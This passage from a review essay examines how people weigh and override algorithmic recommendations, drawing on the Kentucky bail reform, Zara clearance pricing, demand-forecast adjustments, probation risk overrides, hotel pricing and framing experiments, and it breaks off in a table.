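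People in the model therefore follow recommendations too closely and make less use of what only they know. The effect is greatest when they are unsure, because a judge who knows how the defendant will behave expects no mistake and so fears no penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than no recommendation, for instance when the penalty is very large and the algorithm has much less information than the person.

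The damage can also be modest. In the simplest example, the person and the algorithm each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends the safe option when its number is above one-half. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a person is wrong 25% of the time whether they decide alone or always follow the recommendation. Combining the recommendation with their own number in the best way lowers that to 12.5%. A coefficient of 2.25 raises the error rate to about 14.3%, which is still well below the 25% for deciding alone.

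In the letting example, the model implies that advice to raise the rent and advice to lower it both make the recommended price more attractive to the owner. This assumes that any tenant who would pay one rent would also pay a lower one. When the AI recommends $1,170, keeping $1,000 means probably missing out on $170, which now counts as a loss, so the owner who refused to raise the price when $1,000 was the reference point accepts. When the AI recommends $830, keeping $1,000 is still better, but its advantage shrinks from $95 to the equivalent of $22.

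This explanation fits the Basel control group better than ordinary loss aversion does, because those participants relied equally on advice to raise and advice to lower, and they were presumably unsure about the right price. The support is weak, though, because anyone who thought the AI knew more about rents than they did would also follow its advice in both directions.

McLaughlin and Spiess expect the penalty to be larger for one kind of mistake than the other in many workplaces. When a judge releases someone against advice and that person commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody finds out when the judge jails someone who would have behaved well. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a lawsuit. People in such jobs are therefore likely to follow cautious advice especially closely. Loss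 aversion alone doesn't create this imbalance, since it multiplies the loss from either mistake by the same factor.

Their advice to designers follows from the model:

- Give the recommendation that people follow too closely less often. If judges rarely dare to overrule advice to jail, the algorithm should recommend release in some borderline cases where it would otherwise have recommended jail. The proof covers small penalties and needs some technical assumptions.
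- Let the algorithm answer "don't know" when it is unsure. This tells the person that the case is a close one and leaves them free to use their own information.
- If people read a risk score as a recommendation, consider withholding scores in the middle of the range. This would only do harm if people used scores perfectly, but it can help if a middling score makes them afraid to disagree.
- If people already have the full risk score, don't add an explicit recommendation, because it gives them no new information and only distorts their choice.

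All of this assumes that the designer and the decision-makers agree about how bad each mistake is. If they disagree, the designer may want decision-makers to follow recommendations more closely than their own judgement would suggest. Kentucky is a real example.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges release many defendants without money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail. Judges already had access to the predictions behind these recommendations, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could use the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of its prediction. This is usually impossible because the two arrive together.

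The algorithm was a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points, mostly for criminal history. A court officer phoned the judge, described the case and could report whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge decided within minutes. After the change, the state recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

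About 90% of defendants qualified for the lenient recommendation, but only 32% of defendants received lenient bail before the change. The state could have attached a stricter recommendation to the same risk scores, so the cut-off reflected a policy choice as well as a prediction.

The recommendation gave judges no information about risk beyond the risk level, but lenient bail still rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants. This suggests that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point cut-off, before and after the change. Near the cut-off, the recommendation raised lenient bail by about 6 percentage points, from a base of 16%.

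The same law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, and this could explain part of the change. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining 20%, the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges would hardly need an algorithm to recognise these people as low-risk, so this is good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk.

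Albright argues that the recommendation made a visible mistake less damaging for the judge. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can expect criticism, but if the state recommended the release, some of the blame falls on the state. In the earlier example, if the recommendation halves the harm that a bad release does to the judge, the highest risk the judge will accept rises from 25% to 40%.

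This differs slightly from McLaughlin and Spiess's account, which adds a penalty for mistakes made against advice, while Albright's reduces the penalty for mistakes made in line with it. For advice to release, Albright's version explains blame more plausibly, because the public never learns which jailed defendants would have behaved well. Judges would therefore have little reason to fear criticism for ignoring the advice, but good reason to welcome its protection if a defendant they released behaved badly.

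However, Albright did not observe blame or judges' fear of it. The results suggest that recommendations do more than convey risk, but fear of blame is only one possible explanation. Judges may instead have accepted the legislature's view of how much risk is tolerable, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. The Kentucky results also can't show whether judges follow lenient advice more closely than harsh advice, because the state gave only lenient advice.

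*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers some evidence about harsh advice. Just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. We would expect this if judges worry about mistakes that voters can see. But judges may become tougher before elections anyway, in which case they would have detained more high-risk defendants without any recommendation.

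A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk-tool reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the advice. The incarceration finding is compatible with the Kentucky result, because some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway.

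### When one mistake really does cost more

All these accounts involve something beyond the practical consequences of the decision, such as a reference point or fear of blame, but people may resist advice in one direction simply because mistakes in that direction do more harm. McLaughlin and Spiess's basic rule already allows for this. If a bad release does three times as much harm as an unnecessary jailing, a judge should release only defendants whose risk is 25% or less. The judge will therefore often reject advice to release and accept advice to jail.

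The same reasoning applies to rent. The expected rents of $900, $936 and $805 assume that an empty apartment costs the owner only the missing rent. But the owner may also have to borrow to pay the mortgage, or pay someone to look after the place. If these extra costs exceed $360, keeping the price at $1,000 is better on average than raising it to $1,170. If they exceed about $1,360, lowering it to $830 is best. An owner with costs that high may follow advice to lower and ignore advice to raise because that is the best choice on average, not because of loss aversion.

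Loss aversion is therefore hard to identify from choices alone. Someone who gives an ordinary loss 2.25 times its proper weight makes the same choices as someone for whom the loss really is 2.25 times as bad. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know how bad the loss actually is for each person, and in most real decisions only the decision-maker fully knows that.

Whether the extra weight is an error depends on how we treat the added pain of being wrong after going against advice. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that this pain affects the decision but should not count when we judge how good the decision was. They note that a designer could count it, and the person's choices would then no longer be too cautious by the designer's standard. A doctor's fear of a lawsuit, for example, is a real burden on the doctor, even if it leads to tests that do the patient no good.

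Unequal costs don't explain the Basel result either. The gap between how participants treated advice to raise and advice to lower depended on whether they received an explanation. Even if they imagined what an empty apartment would cost an owner, that cost would have been the same in both cases.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A useful experiment would give participants real money and tell them the chance of finding a tenant at each price. They would set an initial price, receive a random recommendation to raise or lower it, and then set a final price. Since they would already know the odds, the recommendation would give them no new information. The experiment would leave out explanations so that differences in their persuasiveness couldn't affect the result.

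The researchers would then vary the conditions one at a time to test the explanations, which predict different results. Some participants would start with $1,000 and lose money if they did worse, while others would start with nothing and receive the rent they earned. Final payments would be the same in both groups. Some participants would receive no recommendation, and for some, an observer would see both the recommendation and the outcome.

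| Explanation | Start with $1,000 instead of nothing | Add an uninformative recommendation | Add an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion from the starting position | Preferred price changes | No effect | No effect |
| Recommendation as reference point | No effect | Prices move toward it | No effect |
| Fear of blame | No effect | Prices move toward it only if someone is watching | Stronger pull toward it |
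| Unequal costs | No effect | No effect | No effect |

More than one explanation could be true, in which case the results would show how much each contributes. The researchers should also charge some participants a fee if their apartment stays empty. If people respond only to actual costs, they should choose the price with the highest expected payment when there is no fee, and lower it by about as much as the fee justifies as the fee rises. If they already set the price too low without a fee, actual costs can't be the whole explanation.

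Such an experiment would need at least 450 people in each group to detect a 5-point change in the gap between advice to raise and advice to lower, assuming that weights of advice varied as much as they did in Basel and that each person received three recommendations in each direction.

The existing Basel data could provide an easier first test. Loss aversion makes the value function bend sharply at the reference point, so people should often settle on that price. If many final prices equal the initial estimate, that would suggest people measured losses from their own figure, whereas many matches with the recommendation would suggest they used the AI's. Participants in a hurry might also stop at one of those two numbers, so comparing advice to raise with advice to lower would be most informative, because haste should affect both equally.

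## Which way people depart from recommended prices, forecasts and risk scores

People who override recommendations at work often do so more in one direction than the other. When country managers at the fashion retailer Zara departed from a recommended sale price, they usually set a lower one. US probation officers who override a risk level almost always raise it. Direction therefore matters outside the apartment experiment too, although these records measure something slightly different from what the Basel researchers did.

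Unlike the Basel data, workplace records rarely include people's initial estimates. If a system recommends $1,000 and the owner asks $950, the owner may have planned to ask $900 and moved halfway to the recommendation, or planned to ask $950 and ignored it. Either way, the owner's own judgement was lower than the system's. When overrides mostly go in one direction, this therefore mainly shows that people consistently disagree with the system in that direction. It doesn't show that they take one kind of advice less readily than the other, and only data on outcomes can show whether they were right to disagree.

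### Price cuts at Zara

Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season, and one manager per country sets the prices, usually every week. Before 2008, managers worked from a report that showed how many weeks the remaining stock would last at the current rate of sale. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that they followed a simple rule of cutting the price if the stock would outlast the sale. They also cut prices to merge two price groups into one, which left them with fewer decisions. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

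Following this rule can reduce revenue. Suppose a store has 600 tops and eight weeks left to sell them. At €15 it sells 50 a week, so it takes in €6,000 and has 200 tops left over. At €9 it sells 75 a week and clears everything, but takes in only €5,400. A store following the old rule would cut the price and take in €600 less.

In 2008 Zara introduced a program that forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue. A trial in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara paid managers in proportion to revenue, so it expected them to follow the recommendations without being forced. By the winter sale of 2010 the system covered 56 countries. In 34 of them Zara owned the stores, and managers had to use the system but could override it. In the other 22, franchises ran the stores and were completely free to set prices.

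| Winter 2010 | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara's own stores | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Franchises | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

When they departed from the recommendation, own-store managers went lower 58% of the time and franchise managers 72% of the time.

Part of this lean comes from a company rule that prices could not rise during the sale. At least half of the recommendations were to leave the price unchanged, and a manager who disagreed with one of those could only go lower. Managers could go above the recommended price only when the system recommended a cut, by cutting less or not at all. They did so in about 16% of all cases, which is roughly a third or more of the cases where the system recommended a cut. The published shares therefore don't show which way managers would lean if they could always choose either a higher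 or a lower price.

The circumstances in which managers departed from the recommendations are better evidence of the old rule's influence. The probability of a departure rose by about 0.9 percentage points in own stores and 1.0 in franchises for each extra week that the stock would last at the current rate of sale. Managers also merged price groups faster than the system recommended. Each additional price group made managers in own-store countries 2.6 points more likely to depart, as if they were simplifying their task in the old way, but made those in franchise countries 1.5 points less likely to depart, as if they were leaving the harder cases to the system.

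Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the pattern to habit and to the screen, which still displayed the old stock figures prominently. Managers might also have learned something from slow sales that the forecast had missed, in which case a price cut would be sensible. The 2008 trial counts against this as a general explanation, because the system's prices earned more on average. But nobody can observe what a particular top would have earned at the price the manager rejected, so the data don't show which cuts were mistakes.

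### Two changes to Zara's screen

In summer 2011, Zara tried to shift managers' attention from stock to revenue by adding a measure to the screen. The measure was clearance revenue so far divided by what the initial stock would have brought in at regular prices. The change had no significant effect on how often franchises followed the recommendations, compared with Zara's own stores, with estimates between 1 and 2 percentage points.

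In summer 2012 Zara added a reference value, the manager's own result for the same products in the same week of the previous year. This lets a manager who can't judge a score of 42 on its own see that it is worse than last year's 47. After the change, the rate at which franchise managers followed the recommendations rose by about 9.5 points relative to own-store managers.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call the second change an improvement in "interpretability". Both changes showed managers how well they were doing on the system's goal, but neither gave a reason for any recommended price, so the second change was not an explanation of the advice in the sense used for the apartment experiment.

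The 9.5 points come from a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in another over the same period. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a mild winter. The result is the effect of the new screen only if franchises and own stores would have changed by the same amount without it.

The timing supports that reading, since franchise adherence was flat after the first change and rose sharply after the second. The flat period also makes it less likely that any new feature would have raised adherence just by reminding managers that the system existed.

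However, Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so there was no untreated group. The researchers used own-store managers as the comparison group because those managers had helped to design the changes. If the reference value also led own-store managers to follow more recommendations, the comparison understates its effect. But own-store adherence hardly changed, and the whole difference came from the franchises, which had started much lower and had more room to improve. Other causes that affected only franchises could therefore have contributed. For example, if Zara's headquarters also encouraged franchises to use the system in 2012, any resulting increase would be wrongly attributed to the screen. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe their findings on the two changes as preliminary.

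The effect also seemed to depend on how closely a manager had followed the system before. Adherence rose by 15.3 points in the quarter of franchise managers who had followed it least and fell by 4.7 points in the quarter who had followed it most. Some of this difference would have appeared without the new screen, because managers whose adherence is unusually low or high in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next. This tendency does not explain the average rise across managers.

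Revenue relative to the value of the stock was also higher in the winter 2013 sale than in 2010. The clothes, customers and economic conditions also changed over those three years, so this is weak evidence that following the system more often caused the improvement. Even then, managers followed fewer than 70% of the recommendations on average.

### Upward and downward changes to demand forecasts

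Demand planners estimate how much of each product a company will sell. They usually start from a computer's forecast and adjust it. Sales later show whether the adjustment helped, so their work is a better test of judgement than pricing is.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer and makers of food, medicines and cleaning products. The companies used simple statistical methods that project past sales forward. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, report that planners at the three manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of the forecasts, typically by 20% when they raised a forecast and 14% when they lowered one.

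Overall, the manufacturers' adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points. If the companies had kept only the downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points. Over a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and the company sells 580. Large adjustments helped more than small ones, perhaps because planners need a good reason to risk a large change.

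The 20-point figure probably exaggerates the difference, because percentage errors have a limit when forecasts are too low but not when they are too high. If a company sells 100 units, a forecast can be at most 100% too low, but it can be 200% or 300% too high. A few very optimistic forecasts can therefore dominate the average. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, a measure that does not have this weakness. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, interpret the pattern as a bias towards optimism. Planners hear about promotions from colleagues in sales and marketing, who expect them to succeed.

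The retailer's planners looked far worse. Their upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin learned in interviews that these planners were often estimating how much stock they needed to avoid running out, rather than how much they were likely to sell. A planner who expects to sell 500 units but raises the "forecast" to 550 for safety has not misjudged demand. The practice may still have been wasteful, since the planners had never worked out how much safety stock was worth its cost, but we can't tell that from the error figures.

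Later researchers found the same difference between upward and downward adjustments in much larger data sets. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones usually improved it, particularly when they were large. The researchers found little evidence that planners made good use of information the computer lacked. A statistical correction for bias improved the adjusted forecasts, which is good evidence that part of the problem is bias, because such a correction works only if the errors follow a predictable pattern.

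*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) reports better results for planners. Across more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions at two companies, planners were good at choosing the direction of an adjustment and the size of downward adjustments, but not the size of upward ones. This is hard to reconcile with the results from the British manufacturers, where so many upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, although planners there were still right more often than wrong. A method that relied on planners only for what they did well was about as accurate as the usual procedure, and in an online experiment it reduced planning time by 38%.

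All these comparisons may be flawed if the data record sales instead of what customers wanted to buy. A company that lowers its forecast may order less stock, which limits how much it can sell. Some downward adjustments will then look accurate because they helped cause the low sales they predicted.

#### Forecasts from AI systems

Planners seem to treat AI forecasts much as they treat older forecasts. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) covers 30 million AI forecasts at a large European retailer. Planners made large upward adjustments more often than large downward ones, and the upward ones were often inaccurate. On average, their changes did not improve accuracy.

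Calling a system AI can still affect how much people correct its forecasts. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was replacing a traditional model with an AI system. With both kinds of system, people lowered forecasts that tended to be too high and raised those that tended to be too low. They made smaller adjustments as a system improved. They made larger corrections when an AI performed badly than when a traditional model performed equally badly, perhaps because they had expected more of the AI. The laboratory results are better evidence for the label's effect, because the retailer changed the system as well as its name.

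### Risk levels in federal probation

US federal probation officers use a scoring tool to decide how closely to supervise people after a conviction. It gives each person a total of 0 to 18 points based on 15 factors, such as criminal history and drug use, and assigns one of four risk levels. An officer can override the level with a supervisor's approval. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the level for 10.6% of them, and about 99% of those overrides raised it.

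Nearly half of the people concerned were already at the lowest level, so any override for them had to raise it. But officers also raised the level in more than 98% of overrides for people in the two middle groups, where they could have lowered it instead. They lowered the level for 33 of the roughly 22,000 people at the highest level.

Almost half of the overrides followed a policy that expressly allowed them for people convicted of sex offences, and officers moved 93% of this group to the highest level. Another 5.1% of the whole population received a discretionary override, which the officer had to justify in writing. These discretionary overrides are better evidence of officers' own judgement, and about 98% of them raised the level.

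If the officers had useful information that the tool lacked, their risk levels should have predicted rearrest better than the tool's. To test this, Cohen and colleagues compared pairs of people, one rearrested within two years and one not, and calculated how often the rearrested person had the higher risk level, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Among people with discretionary overrides, the tool's original levels scored 0.67 and the officers' levels 0.63. For sex offences the score fell from 0.66 to 0.51, which is unsurprising because the overrides put almost everybody at the same level.

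The rearrest rates show that the officers' levels went wrong at low-to-moderate. Among people with discretionary overrides, 20.6% of those the tool had rated low-to-moderate were rearrested. Officers then filled that level almost entirely with people the tool had rated low. Only 7.6% of this new group were rearrested, about the same as the 7.4% for everyone in the discretionary group the tool had rated low.

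Closer supervision might explain some of this. If officers correctly identified dangerous people and then kept them from reoffending, those people's rearrest rate would look low because the override had worked. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the old and the new levels. But the overall rate had to be the same whether or not supervision worked, since both sets of levels describe the same people. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers would have to compare people with the same risk who received different amounts of supervision.

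Over half of the reasons officers wrote for discretionary overrides concerned things the tool already measured, most often drug or alcohol problems. An officer who raises the risk level because of a drug problem counts it twice, unless the problem is worse than the score reflects. Other officers cited electronic location monitoring, which adds to the officer's work but doesn't make the person more likely to commit a crime. Those officers were using the risk level to plan their workload, much as the British retailer's planners used a forecast to plan their stock.

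### Hotel prices and the effort of changing them

Hotel managers mostly depart from recommended prices by leaving the old price unchanged. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels that used an outside company's pricing algorithm. The hotels were fairly small and family-run, and pricing took up little of a manager's week. The recommended price for a given room and date changed about every seven days, but managers changed the actual price only about every 35 days.

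Managers could accept a recommendation with one click, but to set any other price they had to open another screen and type it in. When they changed a price, they matched the recommendation exactly 84% of the time, and 95% of the time if the recommendation had moved by at least 10%. Standard theories of advice would predict the opposite, that people become more suspicious as recommendations become more extreme. Garcia and colleagues suggest that a large change gets the attention of busy managers, who then act on it in the quickest way.

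When managers typed in their own price, they changed it by 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation. For example, if the recommendation had risen from €100 to €110, they would typically charge about €107. Adjusting only partway leaves the price below a recommendation that has risen and above one that has fallen, so this habit does not keep prices consistently above or below the recommendation.

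The hotel data come closest to the apartment experiment, because each recommendation can raise or lower a known price. Garcia and colleagues report that actual price changes rose almost linearly with recommended ones. This suggests that managers who acted on the advice treated increases and cuts much the same, as the Basel control group did. The evidence is limited because most of the changes matched the recommendations exactly, and the figures for how often managers acted at all combine increases with cuts.

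Managers may have had good reasons for stopping at €107. They have information that the algorithm lacks, for example that the hotel's chef is away. They are also most likely to type in a price when they disagree with the advice, so in an ordinary case they would probably give the advice a weight higher than 0.72.

The recommended price changes may also be exaggerated. The pricing company gains when hotels earn more but doesn't share the manager's effort in changing prices, so it would like managers to change them more often. Recommending a larger change makes the effort seem worthwhile. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommended changes are about 20% larger than the data justify, so that the algorithm would recommend a 12% increase when its data justified 10%. They inferred this from a mathematical model of managers' behaviour and did not have access to the algorithm. If they are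 right, it is sensible for managers to change prices by less than the algorithm recommends.

In the same model, leaving prices unchanged costs hotels much more than misjudging the advice does. Compared with never changing a price, managers' decisions reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1 to 2%. Letting the algorithm set prices would reduce them by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel, and about 80% of that gain would come from changing prices more often. Managers' own information could be very accurate, but they seldom took the time to use it. This low reliance has little to do with trust, so explaining the recommendations would probably increase reliance less than making prices easier to change.

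### When overriding a price costs both sides

In most workplaces, nobody can see what would have happened if the person had accepted the advice. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, could measure this more directly in a laboratory. Their 300 participants played in pairs as competing firms. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was 4 or less. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 per round.

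The algorithm was designed to keep both firms charging 4. If one firm undercut the other, the algorithm recommended a price of 1 until both had charged 1, and then recommended 4 again. A firm that undercut by charging 3 would earn 180 in that round and 30 in the next, a total of 210, compared with 240 if it had stayed at 4. Participants had practised against the algorithm and seen how well it performed.

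People were more willing to use the pricing algorithm when they could override it. One group could let the algorithm set all their prices for a whole game, and chose to do so in 53% of decisions. Another group could receive the algorithm's prices as recommendations they were free to override, and chose to receive them in 82% of decisions. This second group often overrode the recommendations. Depending on the game, they departed from a recommended price of 4 between 21% and 50% of the time, and raised a recommended price of 1 between 32% and 43% of the time. Those who departed from 4 charged 2.21 less on average, and those who departed from 1 charged 1.66 more.

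The direction of these departures depended on the recommended price. A firm would sell nothing at a price of 5 and earn nothing at 0, so people who rejected a recommendation of 4 had to go lower and people who rejected 1 had to go higher. Looking only at the overrides of 4 would wrongly suggest that people prefer low prices.

When both firms used the algorithm, each earned 120 per round if the algorithm set the prices, but about 69 if participants could override it. Raising the algorithm's price of 1 reduced earnings because it delayed the return to 4. Normann and colleagues suggest that some participants cared more about beating their opponent than about their own earnings, and that others lost faith in the advice after it lost them a sale. But customers benefited, paying about 2.2 on average by the fifth game in the group with recommendations, compared with 3.1 in a group with no algorithm.

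### Why the side differs between settings

People usually depart from a recommendation in the direction that protects them from the outcome they most want to avoid. Zara's managers disliked unsold stock and set prices too low for the system's purposes. The British retailer's planners disliked empty shelves and set forecasts too high. Both groups were concerned with stock levels, but Zara's system was calculating revenue and the British retailer's was calculating likely sales. Whether such departures count as bias depends on whether the person is aiming for the same number the system is designed to produce.

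Accountability probably leads probation officers to raise risk levels because, like the Kentucky judges, they can expect more blame for leniency than for excessive caution. But Cohen and colleagues cite a Canadian study of 3,646 people on probation or released from custody, in which 144 of 237 overrides lowered the risk level. Those overrides also made the tool's predictions worse, so officers can err towards leniency as well as caution. Local policies may account for the difference.

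The screen also makes some goals and actions easier to keep in mind than others. Zara's screen displayed the weeks of stock remaining, and the hotels' screen made it easier to copy a price than to think about one. In the experiment in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), people designed their own pricing algorithms. Prices rose when the design screen offered a default algorithm or encouraged people to avoid price wars. Advice from a language model had no detectable effect beyond that of the encouragement.

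The evidence of bias is strongest in demand planning, where forecasts can be checked against sales and the same pattern recurs across many companies. Even there, the evidence is much stronger for upward adjustments than for downward ones, which often contain useful information. The probation results also point to bias, though the effect of supervision is uncertain. For Zara and the hotels, the evidence that managers lose money by departing from the advice comes from one trial and one model, and it concerns departures as a whole. A company could test individual departures by applying the recommended price in a random half of the cases where a manager wants to override it, then comparing revenue between the two halves.

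## Describing the outcomes, the adviser and the advice

In workplace records, the wording of the advice, the recipient's pay and the quality of the system can vary together. Experimenters can hold the quality of the advice constant and change only a description. They have described the same payoffs as gains or losses, given the same kind of adviser different labels, and argued for the same recommendation in different ways.

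Some of these changes affected reliance more than the direction of the advice did in the Basel apartment experiment. But the results for gains and losses conflict, and few of the experiments show that people became better at judging when to rely on the advice, rather than just relying on it more.

### Gains and losses

In experiments reported in *Humans’ Use of AI Assistance*, Jesse Bockstedt and Joseph Buckman found that people preferred human help to AI help, but delegated to both at similar rates when they could lose money. They found this across tasks of differing complexity and incentives of different sizes. They attribute the change to greater "situational awareness", meaning that people who could lose money were more alert to the task.

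Losing the preference for human help was an improvement, because participants had seen the AI do better. But participants who delegate as readily to the weaker assistant as to the better one are still not making full use of that evidence. The two delegation rates can also become equal because people delegate less to the human, which would not mean that they rely more on the AI.

In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024) expected a similar result but found the opposite. 200 students at Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences in Germany worked through 50 rounds of a tedious coding task, so that they would feel they had earned their pay. Half received €5 in cash and half earned €2. Each student then chose whether an algorithm or a human expert would make an investment decision for them.

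| Version | Earned first | Result of the investment | Chance of ending with €5: algorithm | Chance of ending with €5: human | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of loss | €5 | Lose €3 or nothing | 70% | 60% | 23% |
| Chance of gain | €2 | Gain €3 or nothing | 70% | 60% | 9% |

This is framing in the strict sense, because everyone finished with either €2 or €5, at the same odds in both versions. Choosing the human cost a student 30 cents on average. No attitude to risk could justify that choice, since the algorithm offered a better chance of the same prize. The researchers had predicted that fewer students would choose the human when they stood to lose money, because loss aversion should make the ten-point difference in odds matter more.

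The share of students who relied on the algorithm was 14 percentage points higher among those who saw the decision as a chance of a gain (p = 0.007; 95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 24 points). Because the algorithm was better by design, their greater reliance was also more appropriate. Bizer and colleagues suggest that people avoid algorithms more when the consequences feel serious, as some of these researchers had found in earlier experiments.

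Bizer and colleagues summarise a 2023 experiment by Yongling Lin and others in which gains and losses affected how people responded to a human's recommendation, but not how they responded to a computer's.

Different preferences in the gain versions may explain part of the conflict. Bockstedt and Buckman's participants strongly preferred human help when they stood to gain, so the threat of a loss had room to reduce that preference. At Ostfalia, only 9% of students chose the human in the gain version, which left little preference to reduce. The Ostfalia students also read the exact odds before choosing, so they had little to learn by paying closer attention. This could explain why the threat of a loss did not improve their choices, but not why it made them worse. An experiment could test the role of attention by giving some people the odds and letting others work them out from the assistants'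 past results.

#### A penalty for wrong answers

Closer attention may also be useless if people can't recognise the AI's errors. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, the task that Schemmer and colleagues had used. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then answered again. They earned $0.50 for each correct answer, and on some reviews they also lost $0.80 for each wrong one. The researchers chose 24 reviews on which the AI was right half the time, so they could measure both over-reliance and under-reliance.

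With the penalty, participants spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but they did not use the advice better. Among those who saw no explanation, relative self-reliance fell by about 6%, meaning they gave up more right answers for wrong advice. The payment scheme did not predict relative self-reliance or relative AI reliance to a statistically significant degree. People can tell these reviews apart only about 55% of the time, so taking more care could hardly help.

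The penalty changed the stakes as well as the framing. It raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30, so the experiment can't separate the fear of losing money from the effect of having more at stake. Haduong and Smith also guaranteed everyone at least $20 an hour, which would have made the penalty less threatening to participants who kept this in mind.

The experiment is unusual in varying both the explanations and the payment scheme. The type of explanation predicted how well people resisted wrong advice, but the payment scheme did not. This counts against any general rule that features of the decision matter more than explanations. Explanation type and payment scheme also seemed to interact, since explanations written by a language model improved both measures of appropriate reliance only when there was no penalty.

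For a third set of reviews, participants had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to earn the bonus. Their average time fell from 30 seconds to 20, and their accuracy also fell. Among people who saw explanations, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both dropped, which suggests that they became worse at telling right advice from wrong. Haduong and Smith think that hurried participants relied more on the AI, and one participant reported doing so, but greater reliance alone would also have led people to switch to right advice more often.

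#### Promising a reward or warning of a loss

*The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames* (2025) reports two experiments, with 38 and 74 people, on whether advice works better when its wording matches the payoffs. Participants repeatedly chose between a green card and a blue card, and an adviser recommended one of them. Positive advice promised a reward for choosing the right card, and negative advice warned of a loss from choosing the wrong one. The researchers told participants that the adviser had more information than they did and was right more than half the time, but did not present it as an AI.

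The researchers used a model of learning to estimate how much weight, ω, each person gave the advice. In simplified form:

chance of choosing the recommended card = ω × chance based on the adviser's record + (1 − ω) × chance based on one's own experience of the cards

Suppose the adviser's record would lead someone to choose the recommended card 70% of the time, and their own experience would lead them to choose it 40% of the time. An ω of 0.5 then gives a 55% chance of choosing it. Researchers calculate the weight of advice directly from a person's answers, but they have to infer ω, and the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how people learn.

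Participants gave more weight to positive than to negative advice. Positive advice had more influence when they could only gain, and negative advice when they could only lose. However, this matching effect appeared in the estimates of ω but not consistently in participants' choices, so the evidence for it is weak.

The extra reliance on positive advice was not an improvement. In the first experiment, the adviser was right 60% of the time, while at any given time one of the cards had a 70% chance of winning. Which card was better changed from time to time, so advice could help someone who had lost track. But a participant who knew the better card would have done best to choose it regardless of the advice.

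### Performance pay and a mention of human experts

Greiner and colleagues used a task much like the Basel one, but with true prices, so they could check whether people who relied more were also more accurate. Their 1,489 participants each estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb listings in Vienna. About a third received no advice. The others gave an initial estimate, saw an algorithm's recommendation, and gave a final estimate. The researchers built the algorithm from 5,426 real listings.

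Some participants read only about the algorithm, while others read that the advice also drew on the expertise of five people who knew the Vienna property market. The advice predicted the true prices about equally well under both descriptions. Participants received fixed pay, pay based on their own accuracy, or pay based on their rank in a tournament.

The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the weight of advice, in percentage points. The rows on pay compare people who read only about the algorithm.

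| Change | First listing | Listings 2–5 | Listings 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
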